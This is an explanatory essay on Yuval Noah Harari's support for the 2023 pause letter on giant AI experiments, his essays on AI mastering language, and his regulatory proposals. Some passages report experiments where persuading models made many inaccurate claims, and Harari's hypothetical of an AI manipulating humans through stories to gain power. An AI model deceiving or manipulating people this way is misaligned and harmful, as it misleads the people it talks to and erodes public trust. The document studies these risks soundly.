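# Yuval Noah Harari and the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

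## The pause letter and Harari's signature

Yuval Noah Harari, born in 1976, is an Israeli historian and a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He began as a specialist in medieval and military history and reached a worldwide audience with *Sapiens* (2011), a history of humankind, and *Homo Deus* (2015), about its possible future. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the "pause letter"), which called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Signing it was one of several public steps Harari has taken to try to slow AI down or have it regulated.

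The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up the institute, an American nonprofit, in 2014. It campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The letter Harari signed called for a pause only in training, the computing process that produces an AI model. It did not call for a pause in deployment, which means releasing a trained model to users or building it into products. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in mid-March 2023 and offered through its chatbot ChatGPT, is a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes text of its own.

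### The text

The Future of Life Institute's short letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with a complaint that AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asks whether people should let machines fill their sources of information with propaganda, whether to automate every job ("including the fulfilling ones"), whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilization.

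The letter objects to "unelected tech leaders" answering these questions, but does not answer them one by one itself. It says developers should build powerful systems only when they have good reason to think the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger reasons required for systems that could do more. OpenAI had written a month earlier that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter responds that "that point is now."

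So they called on all labs to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the result. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on a long list of institutions:

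- regulators dedicated to AI, with powers to track the most capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, and a system of audits and certificates
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- bodies able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it encouraged labs to keep improving the systems they had. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), first published on 31 March, explained that products already on the market could stay there and that the request applied only to "a very small pool of actors".

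Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define the "power" of a model or how anyone would verify a halt. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a fair measure of power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. On verification, it offered little beyond the letter's general call for tracking.

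### Dates and names

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the institute counts the letter's anniversaries from that day. The public saw it about a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text to an online forum as *FLI open letter* at 04:04 on 29 March, and Kahn's article appeared in Fortune a few hours afterwards. The institute had sent the letter round under embargo, and somebody leaked it.

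*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), published in the New York Times on 24 March, argued that AI with a command of language could manipulate the culture on which democracy rests. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, also signed the pause letter, but the essay does not mention it. Newspaper readers could therefore read Harari's reasons some days before they could see his signature. He may still have signed before the essay appeared, since the institute was collecting names from prominent people for weeks before it published the letter.

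Counts of the signatures vary. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. A study finished within two months of the letter put the figure above 50,000, but the institute's page showed 31,810 in 2026. Vetting may explain some of the gap, because the list initially included false names. Readers commenting on *FLI open letter*, a copy of the forum post on the website LessWrong, noticed that the AI researcher Yann LeCun was on the list although he had never signed. The institute removed such entries and tightened its checks.

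Harari signed the letter. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a report in WIRED magazine on 29 March, named four signatories: the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Tallinn and Musk. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed Harari third of five, after Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. When the six months ran out, Harari supplied a statement for the institute's press release.

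Staff at the Future of Life Institute, not Harari, wrote the letter, in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. According to the institute, the other signatories learned of the text only when they were asked to sign it. Signing did not commit anyone to act, because the demands were directed at labs and governments. It also did not imply agreement with the whole letter, and the institute said it did not expect that. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed but told WIRED that he disagreed with parts of the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He wanted people to get some experience with one model before companies raced to build the next. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University signed and asked the institute to remove his name a day later.

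### Why people signed

Stone was typical, judging by the one study that surveyed signatories about their views. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They asked for half-hour conversations, spoke with 21 signatories, and offered questionnaires to people without the time.

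Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Most did not share the fear of catastrophe either. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

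They wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to go slower than their competitors. Others were addressing regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Nearly all wanted the public to notice. Vardi valued the letter as the first public admission by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market. Most of their worries were about near-term problems such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, who trains software engineers. He held that a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough never to build systems beyond GPT-4, a much stronger position than the letter's.

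About three in four of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to did not contribute, and the two admit to "unabashed sampling bias", so these answers can't be turned into percentages of all signatories. The answers do show that signing the letter is poor evidence that someone, including Harari, believed any particular sentence in it. Harari appears in the study only for his older idea of a "useless class" of people whom AI makes unemployable, which is close to the letter's question about jobs. His views on the other three questions have to be found in his own writing.

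### The labs' answer

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded within days. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him from a podcast released on 31 March. Asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai said, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments, favoured regulation, and regarded the letter as a "conversation starter". Microsoft declined to comment. Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate such ideas.

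An early draft of the letter described GPT-5 as already in training. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was not training it, and the institute removed the phrase. Although the leading lab was not then training the obvious successor to GPT-4, it could start whenever it liked, so this fell well short of a public and verifiable pause.

Pichai's remark about "others" contains the main objection to the proposal, which is that whoever pauses loses ground to whoever does not. A commenter on the LessWrong thread applied this to companies, and argued that OpenAI was clearly ahead, so a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would in practice stop only OpenAI. Its rivals would spend the six months catching up, and several labs would then be about level, instead of one leader having time to spare for safety. Others made the same argument about countries, usually China.

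In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied that the pause covered only the largest training runs, that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The last point is weaker than it looks because the letter called for *at least* six months, and the institute conceded in the same FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer". A rival might well have caught up during a pause long enough to produce the protocols.

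The better defence is that a pause on "all key actors" would stop rivals too, but that depends on enforcement. Tegmark addressed enforcement in September 2023, six months after the letter, in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He argued that China's Communist Party had its own motive to restrain Chinese companies, since it would fear a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) in private hands. He also said that the computing centres that train large models are few and draw so much power that "you can detect it from space". That is at least an outline of how verification might work.

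The institute also had a precedent for a pause. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules, and then resumed. This shows that scientists can stop, but most of those biologists did not work for companies with a product on sale and a competitor about to release a better one.

Other critics rejected the premise. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" that would delay useful applications in education, healthcare and food. The linguist Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the letter's first reference, said the real harms were the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, and had never come from "too powerful A.I." Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University suspected that the letter would feed the hype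 and help the companies it was meant to restrain. The institute replied that it cared about present harms too and saw no conflict, but this does not really answer Narayanan's point.

### What came of it

No lab paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "if anything" sped up, with vast investments in training infrastructure. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the end of 2026 several companies were offering models far more capable than GPT-4.

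Governments did more. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration 28 countries signed at the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's passage of the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European law was under discussion well before March 2023, and the moratorium the letter demanded never happened.

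Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" had been to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, when they were keeping quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and by that measure he was "overwhelmed" by the letter's success. Tallinn gave a similar account in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), saying he had wanted to publicise the experts' fears and see how people responded. Both men were speaking after the pause had failed to happen, whereas in its FAQ of 31 March the institute had called it "the central hope" that the racing companies would stop and coordinate. But Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and the institute also wrote in the FAQ of channelling political will, so he was not necessarily revising his aims in hindsight. His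 account also fits what the early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that spring.

If the institute wanted publicity, it makes sense that it put Harari near the top of its list of signatories. He was a historian with no AI experiments to pause, but he had millions of readers.

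## The New York Times essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin

Harari explained his alarm in a March 2023 New York Times essay written with Harris and Raskin. Harris is a former Google design ethicist, and Raskin is an interface designer. Their American nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology, became known for campaigning against social media built to hold users' attention. Harris also featured prominently in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary on the same subject. In the essay, the three describe chatbots as a sequel to social media.

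### The argument from language

The argument needs neither conscious machines nor robots. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Law, money, religion, science, art and politics all grow out of language, which Harari and colleagues call the "operating system of human culture".
2. AI systems can now produce and manipulate language, and they are improving fast.
3. People rarely see reality directly. They get their political views from journalists and friends and their desires partly from art and religion, and until now other humans supplied all of it.
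4. An AI that supplies the words can therefore change what people believe, and through them what institutions do. If it needed somebody shot, it could tell a human the right story.
5. Social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, and humanity lost, although that AI only chose which posts people saw.
6. Once politics, the economy and daily life depend on the new AI, it will be too late to repair the damage, so societies should buy time now.

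The three give too little support for the step from AI mastering language to AI gaining power. Many people have mastered language without controlling civilization, because other people answer them. AI would differ only if it persuaded much better than humans do, or supplied so much of what people read and hear that human voices got lost. The essay suggests both. The three compare politics and religion to chess, where no human can now beat a computer, and they imagine AI absorbing all of human culture and pouring out speeches, manifestos and "holy books for new cults".

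They also claim that social media's AI increased polarization, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy". As evidence, they link to news reports about Facebook's internal research and to a poll on Republicans' doubts about the 2020 election. Those doubts had another obvious source, since the losing candidate was telling his supporters that he had won. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused Harris and Raskin of asserting causation as fact when the research was inconclusive. She was writing about a video the two released that April, but the objection applies equally to the essay.

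The point about timing is stronger. Harari, Harris and Raskin write that everyone knows the downside of social media, yet nobody has dealt with it because too many institutions are now entangled with it. That is a reason to make rules for AI early, even if social media did less harm than they believe.

### What the essay asked for

Harari, Harris and Raskin call on world leaders to "buy time" to modernise "19th-century institutions" and learn to master AI. They object to the pace of deployment, arguing that systems as powerful as GPT-4 should not enter billions of lives faster than cultures can safely absorb them. They never mention six months or a halt in training, the central demands of the pause letter.

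Harari, Harris and Raskin mainly compare AI with medicine. Drug companies cannot sell a new product without safety checks, and biotech labs cannot release new viruses to impress shareholders. Both rules restrict release, but a drug company may still invent a compound and study it in the laboratory for years before it has permission to sell it. The pause letter would have stopped the AI equivalent of that laboratory work. A reader could therefore accept the essay and reject the letter without contradiction.

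The comparison with drug trials is weak in one respect. A trial looks for defined effects in a limited number of patients, but there is no agreed test for whether a culture has absorbed a chatbot, and Harari, Harris and Raskin do not propose one. The harms they describe might also appear only after millions of people had used the chatbot.

They also address the worry that the West will lose to China if it slows down, answering that deploying uncontrolled AI throughout society "could be the very reason the West loses". This is a good answer about deployment, because a country gains nothing by being the first to release chatbots to its own citizens if they wreck public debate. But it is a poor answer for a government that wants the most capable models for weapons or science, whether or not the public can use them. Slower release would leave labs free to train such models, though it would also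 cut the revenue that helps pay for them.

### The aeroplane and the survey

Harari, Harris and Raskin open the essay by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They then cite a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies. They write that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

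The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Three of the survey's questions touched on extinction, but each participant saw only a random selection of the questions.

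| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 162 | 10% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Asked more widely | 5% (48% of respondents gave at least 10%) |

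Harari, Harris and Raskin's claim that half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance matches the question about losing control of AI, but they worded it like the more general question, whose median answer was 5%. The answers are also odd, because extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that respondents might have found the more specific story more believable, as people often do.

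Techdirt quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objecting that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher", which is half of 162. Weiss-Blatt called the essay's claim false and said the New York Times should correct it. Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, singled out Harari's "over 700" and put the response rate at four percent, roughly 162 out of 4,271.

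Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that the numbers were small because AI Impacts had chosen at random who would see the question, not because people had skipped it. Sundin's four percent is therefore a mistake. The 162 are a random sample of the people who replied, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The answers from Mitchell's 81 people are decent evidence about the views of all 738.

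The survey results are weaker evidence about the 83% who never replied. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Grace's best evidence against this comes from the 2023 survey, whose invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Weiss-Blatt had also pointed to AI Impacts' funders, who at one time included the Future of Life Institute. Grace replied that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which should reduce bias.

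*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. It was published in a journal in October 2025. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, which the aeroplane image leaves out. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon".

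The essay wrongly suggested that 700 people had answered the question, and "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" overstates the standing of people who only needed a paper at one of two conferences. Still, between 40% and 50% of the AI researchers who answer such surveys see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which supports a more modest version of the claim. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, so the exact figure hardly matters to the argument.

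A more serious problem is that aircraft engineers can draw on tests and crash records, while AI researchers are guessing. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction is common among researchers, but it can't establish how likely extinction is.

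### How well AI persuades

Most of the essay is about language rather than extinction, and there is much better evidence on that subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model worked 41% to 52% better than reading a short persuasive message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

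Harari and his co-authors had imagined AI exploiting people's "weaknesses, biases and addictions" and forming intimate relationships with them. In the experiments, however, giving the models personal information about participants increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling them to argue with facts and evidence worked best, and models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, but almost 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The experiments tested only single conversations, so they provide little evidence of what an AI companion might do over several years.

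The comparison with chess has held up better than a sceptic might have expected in 2023. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching did not close the gap, and none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

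AI won by writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

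But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation with an AI therefore has a small lasting effect, much weaker than the essay's "curtain of illusions". Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

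AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. A short conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so AI was often mobilising supporters instead of converting opponents.

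All these researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, most voters will never open the chat window, and those who do can close it. Forewarning people also helps: a short warning cut the persuasive effect by about 46% in the two American studies reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). A British experiment from the same summer, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), similarly found that chatbots persuaded less when people knew the chatbots were meant to persuade them. Harari, Harris and Raskin feared that people might not even realise the curtain was there. These results suggest that telling them makes a real difference, though it does not make them immune.

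### Elections and the forecast for 2028

The three predicted that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Many people expected trouble sooner. Voters were supposed to face a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) in 2024, the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

The best experiment from the 2024 presidential race tested whether chatbots could persuade voters, but didn't measure their effect on the result. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the experiment, reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points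 on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. It estimates that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the chatbots' effect reached double digits. People seem to hold their views on presidential candidates more firmly than those on unfamiliar policies.

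Reach matters at least as much as persuasive power. Suppose a campaign got one voter in twenty to hold such a conversation a month before polling day, and each point on the scale equaled a percentage point of the vote. If the conversation produced a gain of 2.5 points and a third of it lasted, the result would move by about 0.04 percentage points. That could decide only an extremely close race, and the other side could use the same technology.

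Campaigns used AI far more in the November 2026 midterm elections than they had in 2024. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October it had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and it thought the new figure was almost certainly too low. The count shows how quickly campaigns took up the technology, but it doesn't measure how many votes the advertisements changed.

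Campaigns also began using AI for the kind of two-way conversation that works best in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI text messages that let campaigns hear from more voters and sometimes try to persuade them. Even after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

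The forecast for 2028 could well come true if it means that AI will write much of what voters see and conduct many of the conversations. But these reports from the midterms offer little support for the forecast if it means that AI will choose the strategy and the message while humans look on. The closest they come is Bayar's (2026) warning, two days after the vote, in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, that a campaign's chatbot may make voters promises that the campaign does not endorse.

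## What Harari said about the pause, and the rules he proposed in 2023 and 2024

Harari spoke about the pause letter as one of its signatories in September 2023 and October 2024. He did not ask for another pause either time.

### His remarks as a signatory

His September statement appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Harari asked readers to imagine a fleet of highly intelligent aliens reaching Earth within a few years. The aliens might cure cancer and solve climate change, or they might enslave or exterminate humanity. He wrote that AI was such an alien intelligence, except that it was coming "from our own laboratories". He credited the warning to "some of the world's leading AI experts" but did not mention their demand for a pause. He wanted people to act now so that developers would build AI safely, but he did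 not explain how.

None of the seven other signatories who supplied statements called for a new pause either. The institute now recommended registering large concentrations of computing power, auditing powerful systems and requiring a licence to deploy them.

On 3 October 2024, Shirin Ghaffary, an AI reporter for Bloomberg News, interviewed Harari and Raskin on stage for the Commonwealth Club in California. The Center for Humane Technology published the transcript as *Yuval Noah Harari*. Ghaffary reminded Harari that he had signed the letter and that the labs had not stopped. "I don't think anybody expected it," he replied. "It was a PR trick."

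Harari's remark is blunter than Tegmark's explanation to Albergotti that he wanted people to feel safe discussing a slowdown, but the two accounts are compatible. Harari did not write the letter, so his remark is better evidence of what he expected than of what the institute intended. He doesn't seem to have reached this view only in hindsight. Within a few months of signing, he said in a talk in Lisbon that stopping AI's development "is not going to happen", according to CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University.

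Harari still wanted a slowdown. He told Ghaffary that nobody was saying not to develop AI, "just do it more slowly", because people adapt well but need time. He said that most leaders of the AI companies agree after an hour or two of conversation, but then explain that they can't slow down because their competitors won't. When he asks them how anyone will be able to trust the new machines, they expect to work it out. Harari called it the key paradox of the AI revolution that people who cannot trust other humans think they will be able to trust AIs.

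This isn't strictly a contradiction, because a lab can examine its own model every day but can't examine a rival's plans. Harari's argument also requires that examining a model in the lab reveals too little, a claim he made later in the conversation. He argued that a company can show that a system is safe in some narrow sense, but that there is "no way to test history in a laboratory", where armies, political parties and millions of users are missing. He thought that talented people were working on trust in AI when they should have been working on trust between humans. He saw some common ground even with dictatorships, since dictators have always feared powerful subordinates they can't control, and an AI could become one.

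It is uncertain whether Harari also signed the best-known 2023 statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced the statement, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The release named most prominently Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*, noted that at a United Nations (UN) summit that July, Harari talked about machines that make decisions and bots that pass as people rather than warning broadly about extinction.

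### The Economist essay

Harari's first detailed proposals came about a month after the pause letter, in an essay for The Economist on 28 April 2023. Harari's *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, as the Israeli site Ynet titled its reprint, repeats the argument about language from the Times essay and adds three requests:

- companies must put powerful AI tools through rigorous safety checks before releasing them to the public
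- governments should create an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides which medicines may go on sale
- the law should oblige an AI to disclose that it is an AI

Harari called for a halt to "the irresponsible deployment of AI tools in the public sphere" and did not mention training. The next day he went further in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at the Frontiers Forum in Switzerland. He said governments must immediately ban the release of any more revolutionary AI tools until they are safe. He added that he was not talking about stopping all research, and that scientists can study viruses without releasing them.

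The essay asks companies to test for long-term side effects as well as short-term ones, as drug makers do. An agency could catch a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, but it would have little evidence for judging how ten years of chatbots would affect elections. The drug comparison in the Times essay has the same problem.

Harari also answered the fear that slower deployment would help dictatorships, arguing that unregulated AI would cause chaos, which autocrats can contain more easily than open societies can. In the Frontiers talk, he added that democracies make rules by talking, so if AI ruins public conversation before they regulate it, only authoritarian ways of doing so may be left. That is a good reason to act early if the danger to conversation is as large as he believes.

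### Lemieux's objection

The economist Pierre Lemieux criticised the essay on the economics site Econlib in May 2023, but he took the fear seriously. In his view, humanity is running one race to discover the secrets of the universe, including how to build something like intelligence, and another to educate people well enough that swindlers and tyrants can't fool them. He wrote that the future would be bleak if the first race ended before the second.

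Lemieux objected to the proposed remedy. The agency reminded him of Rexford Tugwell, a New Deal planner who wrote in 1932 that people would have to foresee new industries and argue for them before starting them. Lemieux called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from the robots, because the state might turn the robots on citizens who disobeyed. He thought the risk would be much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all share AI freely.

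Harari's essay contains part of an answer. The FDA does not make the medicines it approves, and an AI agency on the same model would not own or run any AI. Harari could also say that leaving AI unregulated would not protect against strongmen if the chaos it causes brings them to power. But the essay proposes no limits on a government's own use of AI, and an agency with power over every release could favour obedient companies. Harari had warned of the general danger in 2020, when he told the World Economic Forum about a "21st century Stalin" with enough data to know people better than they know themselves, but he did not build a safeguard against it into his proposal. When an audience member asked in 2024 whether private or state-sponsored AI development was safer, he answered, "I don't know."

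Lemieux's argument about speed was weaker. He thought artificial minds were unlikely to advance quickly because training costs were rising faster than the resulting gains in intelligence, but they did advance quickly over the next three years.

A reader of Lemieux's post raised a different objection. Millions of people already produce political content for free and attention is scarce, so the reader doubted that more content from bots would change anything. Lemieux replied that if a hundred million bots repeated a false claim, people would find it more believable simply because they saw it everywhere.

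### The disclosure rule and prison for fake humans

In July 2023, Harari explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast why AIs should have to disclose that they are not human (*Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*). He said he learns something when 500 people share a post, but he doesn't care what 500 bots have shared. He argued that societies should ban fake humans as they ban fake money, because both destroy trust. He had no objection to AI teachers and doctors as long as people knew they were dealing with an AI.

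Harari pointed out at the Frontiers Forum that the rule has a practical advantage over a pause because a country can adopt it alone. The European Union or the United States could protect its own public debate even if authoritarian governments refused to follow, whereas a lab that stops training loses ground to one that doesn't. He also argued that the rule would not restrict free speech, since freedom of expression is a human right and bots are not human. This argument is incomplete, because a person who runs a bot may regard its words as their own speech. Still, having to label the bot restricts that person far less than having to switch it off.

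Harari proposed penalties that same month at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Vanham and Gordon report that he suggested a minimum investment in safety and up to 20 years in prison for AI developers who create bots and let them run wild. Fortune's headline, *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail* (2023), refers to executives instead. It matters which group he meant, and customers could also be at fault. A customer who instructs an honest chatbot to pose as a widow looking for love seems guiltier than either the engineer or the chief executive.

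Catching offenders would be harder than sentencing them. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) quotes Harari predicting at the summit that within about a year it would be almost impossible to tell for sure whether one was talking to a real person or a deepfake. If so, the police would have the same trouble. His comparison with money is less helpful here, because genuine banknotes have watermarks and security threads and human sentences have no equivalent. The law would work best against large companies with well-known chatbots. It would do much less against a fraudster running a downloaded model, and a 20-year sentence deters few people who don't expect to be caught.

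Honest labels also have limits. Raskin described to Ghaffary a social network that tells its users that all their followers are AIs. He said that having so many followers still feels good, and that people fall for it anyway. The experiments on forewarning discussed earlier also found that a warning weakens AI persuasion without removing it. Some cases fall outside the rule as Harari states it because they involve no fake humans. He told Ghaffary that people, including some in his own family, ask ChatGPT to write a polite email that says no. The recipient may then ask ChatGPT to summarise it, in which case no human has written or read the email itself.

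Still, the disclosure rule fits Harari's argument better than his other proposals do. His main fear is that people will lose the ability to talk to one another, and the rule protects that ability directly, with few drawbacks.

### Institutions before regulations

By November 2023 Harari was putting less weight on particular rules. Britain had just hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and he told The Guardian that its declaration was a "very important step forward". He was most encouraged that China had signed. But China did not join the summit's more concrete agreement, in which ten governments, the EU and major AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing advanced models before and after release.

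Harari doubted that tests would find every danger. He said everyone understands the one big danger of nuclear weapons, but AI presents a very large number of dangerous scenarios, each fairly improbable, which together amount to an existential threat. Small risks can add up in this way, since twenty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one will happen. But they add up to an existential threat only if the individual scenarios are existential. Harari's main example was a financial crisis in which AI invents products too complex for any human to understand or regulate, and then a crash comes that nobody can explain. He called this catastrophic, but said it would threaten civilisation only indirectly, for instance by setting off wars.

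Harari reasoned that lawmakers can't write the right law in advance if nobody can foresee the dangers. He therefore wanted powerful regulatory institutions that could spot dangers as they arose and react, instead of a long, complicated regulation that might be out of date by the time a parliament passed it. He also wanted AI companies to be liable for damage their products cause.

He expanded on this with Ghaffary a year later, saying that regulation needs eyes before it has teeth. He proposed an international institution with no regulatory powers that would study what was happening in AI and inform countries with no leading labs of their own. It would need huge sums from governments to attract good people. When Ghaffary mentioned that the American AI safety institute had about $10 million, Harari thought it had no hope of competing with companies that had hundreds of billions. He also thought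 a treaty to fund the institution would be easy to verify, because anyone can check whether a country has paid its share, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to enforce against a secret laboratory.

He did not apply that last point to a pause in training, but others could. Tegmark would reply that the largest training runs are hard to hide. Harari had said something similar at the Frontiers Forum. When an editor in the audience objected that anyone could train an AI in a basement, he answered that the most powerful tools still took so much computing power and money that only a few corporations and governments could build them.

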